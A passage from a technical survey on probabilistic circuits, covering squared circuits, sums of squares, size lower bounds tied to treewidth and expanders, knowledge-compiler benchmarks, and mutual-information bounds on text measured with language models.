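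A *probabilistic generating circuit* is more general. It computes a polynomial with one term per subset. The term's coefficient is the subset's probability, and its variables are the items in the subset. For the three towns, this polynomial is (*xy* + *xz* + *yz*)/3. Setting *x* to 0 and the others to 1 gives 1/3, the probability that the road AB is absent. To find the probability that *k* given roads are all present, we replace their variables by *t*, set the others to 1, and take the coefficient of *t*^*k*. For AB, the polynomial becomes (2*t* + 1)/3, so the probability is 2/3.

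Some determinantal processes are hard for monotone circuits in a stronger sense than the guest lists. Suppose each item is a column of a matrix with *r* rows, and the weight of a set of *r* columns is the square of its determinant. If we set the variables of some columns to 1 and the others to 0, the generating polynomial and all its powers are positive exactly when the chosen columns include *r* independent ones. A monotone circuit for any of these powers therefore turns into a Boolean circuit of AND and OR gates, no larger, that tests whether the chosen columns include *r* independent ones. For suitable matrices, Cavalar and colleagues proved that such Boolean circuits need more than polynomial size, and *Derandomized Sunflowers and Radical Lower Bounds* (2026) raised the bound to exponential.

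### Squaring

A circuit with arbitrary negative weights may return a negative number, which can't be a probability, and a program that learns the weights has no simple rule for keeping every output non-negative. *Subtractive Mixture Models via Squaring* (Loconte, Sladek and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by letting the circuit compute any real function *c* and using *c*² as the unnormalised probability.

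Suppose we want a density on a plane that is zero at the centre and high on a ring around it. An ordinary mixture has to place many bumps along the ring. If *r* is the distance from the centre, we can instead subtract a narrow bump from a wide one and square the difference:

*c*² = (e^(−*r*²/8) − e^(−*r*²/2))² = e^(−*r*²/4) − 2e^(−5*r*²/8) + e^(−*r*²).

The integral of e^(−*ar*²) over the plane is π/*a*, so *c*² integrates to π(4 − 3.2 + 1) = 1.8π, or about 5.65. Dividing *c*² by this number gives the density.

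| Distance *r* | Wide bump | Narrow bump | *c* | Density, *c*²/5.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.882 | 0.607 | 0.276 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.607 | 0.135 | 0.471 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.011 | 0.314 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.135 | 0.0003 | 0.135 | 0.003 |

With these weights, *c* is never negative. If training doubled the weight of the narrow bump, *c* would be −1 at the centre, and squaring would turn it into 1.

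Squaring a mixture of *K* components gives *K*(*K* + 1)/2 components, so the two here become three. A deep circuit must be structured-decomposable for its square to stay decomposable and be at most quadratically larger. Only the total and other marginals require the squared circuit. We can evaluate a single data point by running *c* and squaring its output, and training requires recomputing the total only once per batch.

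### Squared and monotone circuits are incomparable

The guest lists show how much smaller squaring can make a circuit. Before squaring, the function 1 − *p* takes one product for the constant and one for each friendship, so 301 products suffice for 100 people and 300 friendships. Loconte and colleagues proved that structured monotone circuits for the squared function need size 2^Ω(*N*) for *N* people, if the friendships form a suitable expander. They conjectured that the same holds for decomposable monotone circuits that follow no variable tree. Cavalar and colleagues' theorem settles the conjecture because it covers every monotone circuit for the same function.

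A squared structured circuit may use weights of either sign, but it can still need to be exponentially larger than a monotone one that computes the same function. Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) proved this in *On the Relationship Between Monotone and Squared Probabilistic Circuits*, using a function that reads *d* bits as a binary number and returns that number plus 1. A monotone structured circuit can add up the place values of the bits that are 1, plus 1, so its size is proportional to *d*. Any structured circuit whose square is this function has size 2^Ω(*d*).

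A squared circuit can need more products than a monotone one because it has to compute the square root of the weight. Suppose the left half of the variables encodes a ten-bit number *a*, the right half encodes a ten-bit number *b*, and the weight is *a* + *b*. A monotone circuit needs two products across this partition, *a* × 1 and 1 × *b*. A squared circuit must compute √(*a* + *b*) before squaring, though it can choose the sign separately for each assignment. Whatever signs it chooses, the matrix of these square roots has rank at least 308, so the circuit needs at least 308 products.

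To see why the rank is so high, we can choose rows and columns where *a* + *b* takes these values:

| | *b* = 1 | *b* = 2 | *b* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***a* = 2** | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| ***a* = 3** | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| ***a* = 4** | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The number in the bottom right corner is a prime larger than all the other numbers. The determinant of the square roots is ±√7 times the determinant of the top left 2 × 2 block, plus terms that involve only the roots of smaller numbers. Adding and multiplying fractions, √2, √3 and √5 can never produce √7, so those terms cannot cancel the first one. The whole determinant is therefore non-zero if the 2 × 2 block's is, and the same argument applies to that block, where √5 is the largest entry. We can continue upwards through all 308 odd primes that *a* + *b* can reach in this pattern.

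This example fixes the partition, but the theorem has to hold for every variable tree. Loconte, Mengel and Vergari independently proved the same separation in *Sum of Squares Circuits*, using a sum in which extra variables select the place value of each bit. For any balanced partition in a tree, some setting of the extra variables leaves a sum of two binary numbers, one on each side of the partition. The extra variables weaken the bound to 2^Ω(√*d*), where *d* is the total number of variables.

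### Sums of squares

The square root causes no problem if we can add several squares. A bit equals its own square, so a bit with place value 8 contributes (√8 × bit)². The sum *a* + *b* is then a sum of 20 squares, one for each bit. Loconte, Mengel and Vergari define a *sum of compatible squares* as a sum of squared circuits that all follow the same variable tree. They prove that these can be exponentially smaller than both earlier kinds by joining the two hard functions with two switch variables. One switch turns on the guest-list weights and the other turns on the sum of numbers. The combined function over *d* variables has a sum of compatible squares of size O(*d*³). Structured monotone circuits need size 2^Ω(√*d*) because of the guest lists, and single squares need the same size because of the sum of numbers.

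Complex weights help for the same reason. If *c* = *a* + *b*i, the squared magnitude of *c* is *a*² + *b*², a sum of two real squares.

Wang and Van den Broeck introduced *Inception circuits*, which add terms both before and after squaring. We can think of a sum node as having a hidden variable that selects one of its children. Suppose the node computes 3*u* − 2*v*. Squaring first and then summing over the hidden variable gives 9*u*² + 4*v*², which has no negative weights. Summing first and then squaring gives 9*u*² − 12*uv* + 4*v*². An Inception circuit can sum over some hidden variables before squaring and others after. It is a squared circuit if it sums over all of them before squaring, and if it sums over all of them after, it can reproduce any structured monotone circuit by using the square roots of that circuit's weights and inputs. Converting an Inception circuit into an ordinary circuit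 over the observed variables at most squares its size.

Every single square is a sum of squares, but nobody knows whether every structured monotone circuit of polynomial size can be written as a sum of squares of polynomial size. A sum of squares of size O(2ᵈ) always exists, because one exists for every non-negative function of *d* bits. Loconte, Mengel and Vergari avoid this question by multiplying a monotone circuit by a sum of squares on the same tree, which gives a class that contains both monotone circuits and sums of squares.

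For variables that can be any real number, they proved a firmer limit. Their starting point is the Motzkin polynomial,

1 + *x*⁴*y*² + *x*²*y*⁴ − 3*x*²*y*².

The polynomial is never negative, because the average of its first three terms is at least their geometric mean, *x*²*y*², but it is not a sum of squares of polynomials. The polynomials being squared could contain only the terms 1, *xy*, *x*²*y* and *xy*², since any other term would produce a power that the total doesn't have. The term *x*²*y*² could then come only from squaring a multiple of *xy*, so its coefficient could not be −3. The example extends to any number *d* of variables. A structured circuit with polynomial inputs and some negative weights computes the extended function with size O(*d*²), but no sum of compatible squares with polynomial inputs computes it at any size.

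A single subtraction closes the gap when the variables have finitely many values. The output of a structured circuit is a sum of products *g* × *h* that share one partition, and

*g* × *h* = ((*g* + *h*)/2)² − ((*g* − *h*)/2)².

Any structured circuit of size *s* is the difference of two sums of squares with total size O(*s*³). It is an open question whether the subtraction is necessary for nonnegative functions.

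Exponential separations need not show up in ordinary data. Loconte and colleagues compared squared and monotone circuits on five sets of continuous measurements, and their best squared circuits fitted the test data better on all five. Loconte, Mengel and Vergari later repeated the comparison on four of these data sets, averaging over several runs. Monotone circuits did better than single real squares on three of the four, and the real squares were unstable to train. Squares with complex weights and sums of squares did better than both, though using more than four squares brought little gain.

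### Bounds that survive

Negative constants do not reduce the size of deterministic circuits that never output a negative number, so the lower bounds for these circuits still hold when negative constants are allowed. Squaring a deterministic circuit does not help either, because at most one child of each sum node is non-zero for any input, and so the products of two different children are zero. Loconte and colleagues proved that the squared circuit is then monotone and has the same structure and size as the original.

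Rank bounds survive because they never depended on the signs of the products. De Colnet and Mengel used this to prove a bound for structured circuits that holds for every variable tree. Their function has one bit for each vertex of a graph. Each edge contributes a factor of 2 if at least one of its endpoints is 1, and a factor of 1 otherwise. For a single edge that crosses the partition, the matrix is

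| | Right endpoint 0 | Right endpoint 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Left endpoint 0** | 1 | 2 |
| **Left endpoint 1** | 2 | 2 |

Its determinant is −2, so its rank is 2. If *m* edges cross the partition and no other edge joins their endpoints, we can set all the other bits to 0, and the ranks multiply to 2^*m*. Twenty such edges require more than a million products. In an expander, every balanced partition has a number of such edges proportional to the number of vertices *n*, so every structured circuit for the function needs 2^Ω(*n*) size, even with negative weights. Without the decomposability requirement, a circuit can compute the function by multiplying one small factor per edge.

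Much less is known about decomposable circuits that have negative weights and follow no variable tree. Rank gives little information about their size, because their products may use different partitions of the variables. De Colnet and Mengel cite a nearly quadratic lower bound, proved by Alon, Kumar and Volk in 2020, as the best known for an explicit function. Proving an exponential bound for this class is a well-known open problem.

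### Marginals that no known circuit can compute

Some functions with easy marginals have no small circuit even in the wider class that Broadrick and colleagues studied, which contains sum-product networks, determinantal point processes and probabilistic generating circuits. Inner nodes in this class may contain higher powers of a variable, provided the output is multilinear and the degrees stay polynomial. The proof uses a function for which the total weight of the assignments with exactly *k* ones is hard to compute. A small circuit in the class would make this total quick to compute, so the function cannot have one.

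This function has *n* variables *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, plus two variables, *y* and *z*, for each triple of them. It equals 1 if, for every triple, *z* differs from *y* and the number of 1s among *y* and the triple's three *x* variables is odd. Otherwise it equals 0.

Any partial observation leaves a system of parity equations, which Gaussian elimination solves quickly. If the equations contradict each other, the marginal is 0. Otherwise, the marginal is 2^(*u* − *e*), where *u* is the number of unobserved variables and *e* is the number of independent equations, because each independent equation halves the number of solutions.

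Counting the solutions with a given number of 1s is much harder. If we observe *y* = 0 and *z* = 1 for some triple, the number of 1s among its *x* variables must be odd. For every other triple, *y* can take whichever value satisfies its equation, and *z* takes the opposite value. This lets us impose any set of three-variable equations on the *x* variables. Exactly one of *y* and *z* is 1 in each of the *n*³ triples, so counting the solutions with *k* + *n*³ ones means counting the ways to satisfy the chosen equations with exactly *k* ones among the *x* variables, which is #P-complete.

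So if some #P problem has no polynomial-time algorithm (FP ≠ #P), no polynomial-time program can construct a circuit in the class for each *n*. Small circuits might still exist that no such program can construct, and ruling them out requires the stronger assumption that polynomial-size circuits cannot solve every #P problem.

The class does capture marginals with *virtual evidence*, that is, with uncertain observations. Every function of *n* bits has exactly one multilinear polynomial that agrees with it. For the distribution of rain (*r*) and a wet road (*w*) in the deterministic bus network, this polynomial is

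0.45 − 0.35*r* − 0.30*w* + 0.50*rw*.

Setting *r* and *w* to 0 or 1 gives the four probabilities. Setting a variable to ½ averages over its two values, so the probability of rain is 0.40, twice the value at *r* = 1 and *w* = ½. Other fractions represent virtual evidence. If a sensor reading is three times as likely on a wet road as on a dry one, setting *w* to ¾ gives 0.25 for rain and 0.225 for no rain, so the probability of rain rises to 0.25/0.475, or about 0.53.

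Answering every virtual-evidence query therefore amounts to evaluating the polynomial at arbitrary points. Broadrick and colleagues turn any fast program that does this into small circuits in their class, assuming an idealised computer that stores real numbers exactly and does each arithmetic step in constant time. Such a program consists of arithmetic steps and comparisons that decide which steps come next. For a given *n*, it has only finitely many possible sequences of steps, so it must follow the same sequence throughout some region of inputs. The arithmetic in that sequence agrees with the polynomial on the region, and two polynomials that agree on a region agree everywhere, so deleting the comparisons leaves a circuit that is correct for all inputs. Whether the theorem also holds for ordinary computers, which store numbers as finite strings of digits, is an open question.

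## How large do circuits become when a model is compiled into them?

If we compile a formula or Bayesian network and the resulting circuit is huge, either the model has no small circuit or the compiler failed to find one. To tell which, we need to know how small a circuit for the model can be. That size depends largely on how the model's variables are connected.

### Treewidth

We can draw a model as a graph, with a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that occur in the same clause or probability table. *Treewidth* measures how far this graph is from being a tree. We cover the graph with overlapping groups of variables, called *bags*, and arrange the bags in a tree. The variables of each clause or table must appear together in at least one bag, and the bags that contain a given variable must form one connected part of the tree. The width of the arrangement is the size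 of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any such arrangement.

In a chain, each variable has lines only to the one before it and the one after it. The bags {x₁, x₂}, {x₂, x₃}, {x₃, x₄} and so on cover every line, so the treewidth is 1. In a square grid of *m* × *m* variables, each variable has lines to its neighbours above, below, left and right. If we work through the grid one variable at a time, going down each column in turn, the boundary between the finished part and the rest always crosses all *m* rows, so we need bags of *m* + 1 variables. No arrangement makes the largest bag smaller, so the treewidth is *m*.

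A small treewidth guarantees a small circuit. For each bag and each combination of values of its variables, the circuit has a node that holds the total weight of everything further down the tree that agrees with those values. Two branches below a bag share only variables in the bag, so once those have fixed values, a product node can multiply the results of the branches. A bag of *w* + 1 yes/no variables has 2^(*w*+1) combinations, and *n* variables need at most *n* bags, so the circuit has *n* × 2^*w* nodes, up to a constant factor. The chain network from the first section has this form, with a node for each of the two states at every position.

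| Treewidth | Nodes for 1,000 variables, 1,000 × 2^*w* | Memory at 8 bytes a node | One pass at a billion nodes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million | 8 megabytes | 1 millisecond |
| 20 | 1 billion | 8 gigabytes | 1 second |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 9 million gigabytes | 13 days |

For a grid, the bound is about 420 million nodes for 20 × 20 variables and 1.8 × 10¹⁵ for 40 × 40.

Darwiche's method for compiling Bayesian networks achieves a bound of this kind. *Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach* (2026) shows that, for any fixed treewidth, the circuit can also be deterministic and follow a single variable tree. Amarilli and colleagues compile an arbitrary Boolean circuit into a structured d-DNNF whose size is proportional to *n* and singly exponential in the treewidth of the original circuit's wiring. An earlier theorem by Bova and Szeider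 gave a doubly exponential bound. At treewidth 10, a singly exponential factor is a number like 2¹⁰, while a doubly exponential one is a number like 2¹⁰²⁴.

Finding the best arrangement of bags is NP-hard. Amarilli and colleagues cite an algorithm that is fast when the treewidth *k* is small, but it guarantees only a width of at most 5*k* + 4. If the treewidth is 10, the algorithm may return an arrangement of width 54, which makes the bound on the circuit's size 2⁴⁴ times larger than the best arrangement would give.

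### Formulas on expanders

Some short formulas have no small circuit, however we arrange the bags. Suppose a security team wants monitoring software on at least one of the two computers joined by each link in a network. The formula has a variable for each computer and a clause "*x* or *y*" for each link. If each computer has three links, the formula for 1,000 computers has only 1,500 clauses.

The formula is hard if the network is an expander, the kind of well-connected graph behind several of the earlier bounds. This means that for some fixed *c* > 0, any group of at most half the computers has links to at least *c* times as many computers outside the group. If *c* is 0.1, a group of 500 computers in an expander has links to at least 50 others, while a run of 500 in a chain has links to at most two. Bova, Capelli and colleagues (2014) proved in *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs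 from CNF Formulas* that every DNNF for such a formula has size 2^Ω(*n*), where *n* is the number of variables. The best earlier bound for any function was about 2^√*n*. Their theorem also showed, without unproved assumptions, that formulas made of clauses can be exponentially smaller than DNNFs, which Darwiche and Marquis had left open.

The proof uses certificates, which are parts of a circuit that are enough to show that its output is true. Installing more monitors never breaks the rule, so the circuit never needs to test that a monitor is absent. Each certificate therefore lists computers whose monitors cover every link. In each certificate, Bova and colleagues find a gate with between a quarter and a half of all the variables below it. Because the network is an expander, many separate links join a computer whose variable is below the gate to one whose variable is not.

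Each of these links has one endpoint, *x*, below the gate and the other, *y*, outside. If one certificate through the gate left out *x* and another left out *y*, exchanging their parts below the gate, as in the rectangle argument, would give a certificate with neither, and the circuit would accept an assignment that leaves the link without a monitor. So either every certificate through the gate includes *x*, or every one includes *y*. The gate therefore forces one particular monitor for each of the separate links.

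We can always remove a monitor from a computer if we add monitors to its three neighbours, and at most eight satisfying assignments lead to the same result. So at most 8/9 of the satisfying assignments include any given monitor, even when we already require others. A gate that forces *k* monitors therefore accounts for at most (8/9)^*k* of the assignments, and the circuit needs at least (9/8)^*k* gates.

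With three links per computer, *k* is at least *cn*/18. If *c* is 0.1, the lower bound on circuit size is below two gates for 1,000 computers and about 2¹⁰⁰ gates for 106,000.

Amarilli and colleagues proved a similar bound for every formula of a broad kind, not just for expanders. If a formula has no negations, its clauses have bounded length and each variable occurs a bounded number of times, then every DNNF for it has size 2^Ω(*k*), where *k* is its treewidth. For the monitoring rule on an *m* × *m* grid, the smallest circuit therefore has between 2^Ω(*m*) and *m*² × 2^O(*m*) nodes. The constants in the exponents leave a wide range between the lower and upper bounds. The lower bound need not hold for formulas with negations, because such a formula can be unsatisfiable whatever its treewidth, and the constant "false" then represents it.

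### Long clauses and other constraints

A single clause with 100 variables joins every pair of them with a line, so the treewidth is at least 99, although the clause has a small circuit. We can avoid this by drawing each clause as a point too, with lines only to its own variables. The clause is then a star, which has treewidth 1. If this graph has treewidth *k*, a formula of length *n* still has a DNNF of size 2^O(*k*) × *n*.

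The guarantee fails if the graph is simplified further by merging points that have exactly the same neighbours. In *Parameterized Compilation Lower Bounds for Restricted CNF-formulas*, Stefan Mengel proves that for every *k*, there are formulas of length *n* whose merged graph has treewidth at most *k* but whose DNNFs all have size *n*^Ω(*k*). For *n* = 1,000 and *k* = 10, with the hidden constants set to 1, 2^*k* × *n* is about a million and *n*^*k* is 10³⁰.

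Mengel's formulas encode lists of parity checks. An earlier theorem implies that some list of 100 checks on 3,200 bits needs a DNNF with at least 2⁹⁸ gates, which is a much stronger bound than the one for expanders at a realistic size. Yet Gaussian elimination counts the solutions almost instantly. Programs such as Cachet and sharpSAT count solutions by a search whose steps form a DNNF, so they are slow on these formulas even if they never repeat a calculation and always choose the best variable to test next.

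A single constraint can require a large circuit if it is not a clause. *A Lower Bound on DNNF Encodings of Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (de Colnet, 2021) shows that some constraints requiring a chosen set of items to weigh at least a given total need DNNFs of size 2^Ω(*n*) for *n*² items. In the paper's example, the items fill an *n* × *n* table. Each item's weight, written in binary, has two 1s, and the position of one depends on the item's row and the other on its column. Choosing one item from each row and column reaches the total exactly. There are *n*! such choices, and the circuit has to accept them all while rejecting every set that falls short.

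Berkholz, Mengel and Wilhelm (2026), in *A characterization of efficiently compilable constraint languages*, determined which types of constraint always compile to small circuits. For any finite list of allowed types, either every system of such constraints has a DNNF of linear size, which an algorithm can find in polynomial time, or some systems need DNNFs of exponential size. For yes/no variables, essentially only "*x* equals *y*" and "*x* differs from *y*" guarantee linear size. Even systems built from the clause "*x* or *y*" can need exponential size, as the monitoring rule shows.

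### Zeros and repeated numbers

Treewidth depends only on which variables interact, not on the numbers in the tables. Suppose an alarm sounds exactly when at least one of 40 independent sensors trips. The alarm's table involves 41 variables, so the treewidth is 40, and the bound of *n* × 2^*w* allows 4.5 × 10¹³ nodes. But a circuit that goes through the sensors one at a time, keeping track only of whether any has tripped so far, needs fewer than 300 nodes.

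Some compilers find such shortcuts automatically. Standard methods of exact inference take time proportional to *n* × 2^*w* on every network, even the easy ones, as Chavira and Darwiche explain in *On probabilistic inference by weighted model counting* (2008). The compilers instead turn the network into a logical formula, with variables for the values and for the table entries. A zero in a table becomes a short clause that rules out one combination, and the compiler can skip every case that contains it. Equal entries in the same table can share a variable. In pathfinder, a network for diagnosing lymph-node diseases, sharing cuts the number of variables for entries other than 0 and 1 from 42,946 to 2,186.

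Chavira and Darwiche give compiled sizes for many networks. The table below lists the largest bag in an arrangement that a program found, so the treewidth may be lower than the bag size suggests. Bag size is measured in equivalent yes/no variables because some networks have variables with more than two values.

| Network | Largest bag | Combinations of values in that bag | Edges in the compiled circuit |
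|---|---|---|---|
| alarm (patient monitoring) | 7.2 | 147 | 5,002 |
| pathfinder (diagnosis) | 15.0 | 33,000 | 137,350 |
| munin3 (nerve and muscle disorders) | 17.8 | 230,000 | 5,337,629 |
| water (sewage treatment) | 19.9 | 980,000 | 291,354 |
| c432 (digital circuit) | 28 | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 13,767 |
| s3330 (digital circuit) | 43 | 8.8 × 10¹² | 2,496,907 |
| blockmap 22-03 (generated from rules) | 104 | 2 × 10³¹ | 76,649,302 |
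| students 06-24 (generated from rules) | 233 | 1.4 × 10⁷⁰ | 36,450,231 |

Standard methods cannot handle the last three networks. Compiling the blockmap network took 61 minutes, but the circuit then processed each new set of observations in under five seconds, including computing a marginal for every variable. The large savings occur in networks that consist mostly of logical rules. In another of the students networks, 91% of the table entries are 0 or 1, compared with 0.9% in the alarm network.

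Two networks, diabetes and munin4, failed to compile on a computer with 2 gigabytes of memory. Munin4 later compiled in nine minutes on a better machine, with a formula that also used equal entries. The diabetes network has *n* = 413 variables and a largest bag of *w* = 17.2, so *n* × 2^*w* is about 62 million. A circuit of roughly that size exists even without using any zeros, so the failure shows only that this compiler did not find one.

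### Current compilers

Even with much more computing power, compilers can handle only slightly harder formulas. In *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested formulas from the 2025 Model Counting Competition, with a limit of 15 minutes and 32 gigabytes of memory for each. The standard compiler d4 finished 76 of them. Their program dkc, which splits a formula into separate cases and sends these to different processors, finished 69 with one worker, 83 with two and 113 with 127. If the work doubles with each extra unit of treewidth, 127 times the computing power adds only about seven units.

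The dkc program leaves each piece of the circuit on the machine that built it, because the whole circuit may not fit on one machine. At 16 bytes an edge, 32 gigabytes holds about two billion edges, or 28 times the largest circuit in the table above. On some formulas, 128 processors were slower than one. Xu and colleagues suspect that splitting a formula into cases can keep d4 from finding a variable order that gives a compact circuit.

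When compilation finishes, the resulting circuit can be small. *d-DNNF Modulo Theories* (2026) compiles formulas that combine logic with statements from a theory such as arithmetic, and most of the compiled circuits have fewer nodes than the original formulas. But this comparison leaves out the formulas whose compilation ran out of time, which tended to be larger. Compilation into ordered or sentential decision diagrams succeeded for very few of the formulas.

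The way a formula is written can also make its circuit larger than necessary. Many compilers accept only formulas made of clauses, and the usual translation into clauses adds helper variables. Derkinderen (2024) showed that circuits compiled from these translations contain irrelevant parts. Removing these parts along with the helper variables made the circuits 77.5% smaller on average.

### Large steps towards a small circuit

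Compilers such as d4 work top-down. They split a formula into cases by choosing values for a variable, and the record of their search becomes the circuit. A *bottom-up* compiler builds a small structured circuit for each clause and combines the circuits two at a time. Every intermediate circuit has to fit in memory, even if the final one is small.

de Colnet and Mengel (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Intermediate Results in Bottom-Up Knowledge Compilation*, proved that the intermediate circuits are sometimes exponentially larger than the final one. They use *Tseitin formulas*, which have a yes/no variable for each edge of a graph. For each point of the graph, the formula says whether an odd or an even number of its edges are "yes". In a triangle with edges *x*, *y* and *z*, for example, it might say that *x* differs from *z*, that *x* equals *y* and that *y* equals *z*, which is impossible. The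 same happens in any graph with an odd number of "odd" points. If we add up the counts at all the points, we count each "yes" edge twice, so the total must be even.

The smallest circuit for such a formula is the constant "false". To get a satisfiable formula, de Colnet and Mengel add a new variable *v* to every clause. The whole formula is then equivalent to *v*, so a single input node represents it. They prove that, for suitable graphs, any bottom-up compilation of this formula must at some point build a circuit of size 2^Ω(*n*), where *n* is the number of variables. This holds for any order of combining the clauses, even if the compiler changes the variable tree along the way.

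Setting *v* to false in all the circuits leaves a compilation of the contradictory formula that is no larger. Its last step combines two satisfiable circuits into an unsatisfiable one. De Colnet and Mengel divide the graph into two parts, both with large treewidth, and show how to turn the two circuits into a single circuit for a satisfiable Tseitin formula on one of the parts. The new circuit's size is at most proportional to the product of the two original sizes. Every DNNF for such a formula is exponentially large in the treewidth of its graph, so if the new circuit needs 2¹⁰⁰ gates, at least one of the original two has about 2⁵⁰ or more.

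Gaussian elimination would expose the contradiction almost immediately, so the difficulty comes from the method rather than the problem. For more ordinary formulas, clause order can make a real difference. In 2007, Narodytska and Walsh found that well-chosen orders kept the intermediate diagrams small for certain product-configuration problems. De Colnet and Mengel leave open whether theory can explain when such orders work, and whether similar orders would help with sentential decision diagrams.

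## Do distributions found in the world need large circuits?

The lower bounds in the earlier sections concern functions that mathematicians chose because they are hard. We have no formula for the distribution of English text or medical records, so we can't prove bounds for them in the same way. But we can estimate the mutual information between parts of the data, and for many circuits this gives a minimum size.

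### Most distributions need a huge model of any kind

If real distributions were arbitrary, no kind of model could represent them compactly. A counting argument shows this, as it does for logical functions. Consider the distributions that are uniform over some half of all *n*-bit strings. There are nearly 2^(2ⁿ) of them, and a file of *b* bits can encode at most 2^*b* different models. If one model is within a total variation distance of 0.1 of two of these distributions, the two are within 0.2 of each other, so their halves share at least 80% of their strings. Very few pairs of halves overlap that much, so each model can approximate only a tiny fraction of the distributions to this accuracy, and nearly all of them need a model of at least about 0.28 × 2ⁿ bits. This is 37 megabytes for 30 variables, 39 terabytes for 50, and 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits for 100.

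The argument depends only on the length of the file, so it applies to sum-product networks, neural networks and computer programs. A neural network with a trillion 16-bit weights is about 20 times too small for 50 variables. Data would not help either, because we could learn almost nothing from a million strings in such a half about whether any other string belongs to it.

Every successful model therefore relies on some structure in the distribution, but different kinds of model can use different structures. A short program can use the rule that defines spanning trees, but a small sum-product network cannot. We need to know which kind of structure real data has.

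### Information across a split

The *mutual information* between two groups of variables is the average number of bits of information that one group provides about the other. It equals the KL divergence from the joint distribution to a version in which the two groups are independent. For rain and the wet road in the deterministic bus network, this divergence was 0.126 with natural logarithms, or 0.18 bits.

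If a circuit follows a variable tree and *k* of its nodes have exactly the variables of one branch as their scope, its output is a sum of *k* products *g* × *h* across that split. Sampling from this distribution amounts to picking one of the *k* terms at random, then drawing one side from *g* and the other, independently, from *h*. The two sides depend on each other only through the choice of term. A choice among *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so the mutual information across the split is at most log₂ *k*.

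A circuit needs at least 2⁴⁰ nodes, or about 10¹², to carry 40 bits across the split. A hidden Markov model, which links each variable to the next through a hidden state, can carry at most log₂ *k* bits from the past to the future if it has *k* states. With 32,768 states the limit is 15 bits, and doubling the number of states adds one bit.

Negative weights do not change this limit. Suppose each entry in the matrix of joint probabilities is divided by the square root of the product of its row and column totals. The mutual information is at most the logarithm of the sum of the squares of the new entries, and that sum is at most the rank of the matrix, which is at most *k*. Squaring a circuit with *k* nodes at the split gives a matrix of rank at most *k*(*k* + 1)/2, so the mutual information across the split in a squared circuit is less than 2 log₂ *k* bits.

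The limit also applies to circuits that only approximate the true distribution. Given any values on one side, the circuit's distribution over the other side is a weighted average of *k* fixed distributions, so it is at most *k* times their unweighted average. The circuit therefore saves at most log₂ *k* bits on average compared with the best model that treats the two sides as independent. If the true mutual information between the sides is *I* bits, the KL divergence from the true distribution to the circuit's is at least *I* − log₂ *k* bits.

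But the limit holds only for splits in the circuit's tree. The 71-node circuit for 20-bit strings with matching halves represents 10 bits of mutual information between the halves, because its tree pairs each bit with its copy, so no node covers exactly one half.

A circuit that uses different trees in different branches can be smaller than the mutual information limit for every balanced split at once. Suppose 10,000 bits are divided into pairs in three ways, and a hidden random choice picks the division in which paired bits are equal. Suppose also that the 15,000 pairs form an expander in which every balanced split separates at least 600 of them. A balanced split then separates at least 200 pairs on average over the three choices. Not knowing the choice lowers the mutual information by at most log₂ 3 bits, so it is at least 198 bits. Every structured circuit therefore needs at least 2¹⁹⁸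 nodes, whatever its tree, while a decomposable circuit with one branch for each choice needs about 105,000. So measuring mutual information in real data gives a lower bound for structured circuits, including hidden Markov models, but not for decomposable circuits in general.

### How much earlier text reveals about later text

In 1951, Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of an English text and found that more context helped them up to about 100 letters. Language models can now do the guessing with far more context. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) used four of them to score passages from 500 books and 500 scientific documents. The models scored each passage twice, once after an equal length of preceding text and once with no context. The difference between the two scores is the number of bits that the preceding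 text saves.

This difference may not equal the mutual information, because the models are imperfect. So for three lengths, Lufkin and colleagues estimated a lower bound on the mutual information by also checking how well each passage fits 288 unrelated preceding texts. The last column of the table gives the number of nodes that a structured circuit for books would need at a split between past and future.

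| Length of past and of future | Approximate words | Books, bits | Scientific documents, bits | Nodes needed for books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 KiB (1,024 bytes) | 170 | 101 | 107 | more than 10³⁰ |
| 16 KiB | 2,700 | 600 | 599 | more than 10¹⁸⁰ |
| 64 KiB | 11,000 | 1,282 | 1,089 | more than 10³⁸⁵ |

The number of bits grows roughly as a power of the length, with an exponent between 0.60 and 0.66 for books. Doubling the length multiplies the number of bits by about 1.5, so it raises the number of nodes to the power of about 1.5.

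These estimates come from samples and are not guaranteed lower bounds. Each uses 96 passages and would be lower if a rare text outside the 288 fit a passage well, for example by quoting it. Even if the true value for 1 KiB were only 60 bits, the circuit would still need 10¹⁸ nodes. There is also evidence that does not depend on language models. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found small but significant correlations between widely separated characters directly in the data.

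A variable tree can split text in other ways than into past and future, but every tree has a branch with between a third and two thirds of the positions. If that branch held every second word, its mutual information with the remaining words would probably be much larger, because neighbouring words depend strongly on each other. Splitting the text at one point is probably close to the best choice.

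These bounds apply only to circuits that match a distribution exactly. A hidden Markov model with 32,768 states must lose at least 101 − 15 = 86 bits on a 2 KiB passage from a book. That is about 0.04 bits per character, while Shannon estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.0 bits per letter. A model could therefore come within several per cent of the best possible likelihood and still lose 85% of the information that the first half of the passage gives about the second.

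Neural networks also have a limit, but a much looser one. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model that reads text in order can carry forward at most a constant number of bits for each number in its stored state. Seven 16-bit numbers can hold 101 bits. A hidden Markov model with 32,768 states stores a probability for each state. At 16 bits each, these probabilities could hold half a million bits, but the model can carry forward only 15 because it uses them solely as weights in an average.

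Transformers, the networks behind most language models, store numbers for every earlier token (a word or part of a word), so their state grows with the text. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, models with a fixed-size state fell behind Transformers later in the text. One such model with 790 million parameters predicted early tokens better than a Transformer with 355 million, but the Transformer had caught up by the later positions of 4,096-token passages.

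### Circuits and Transformers on the same data

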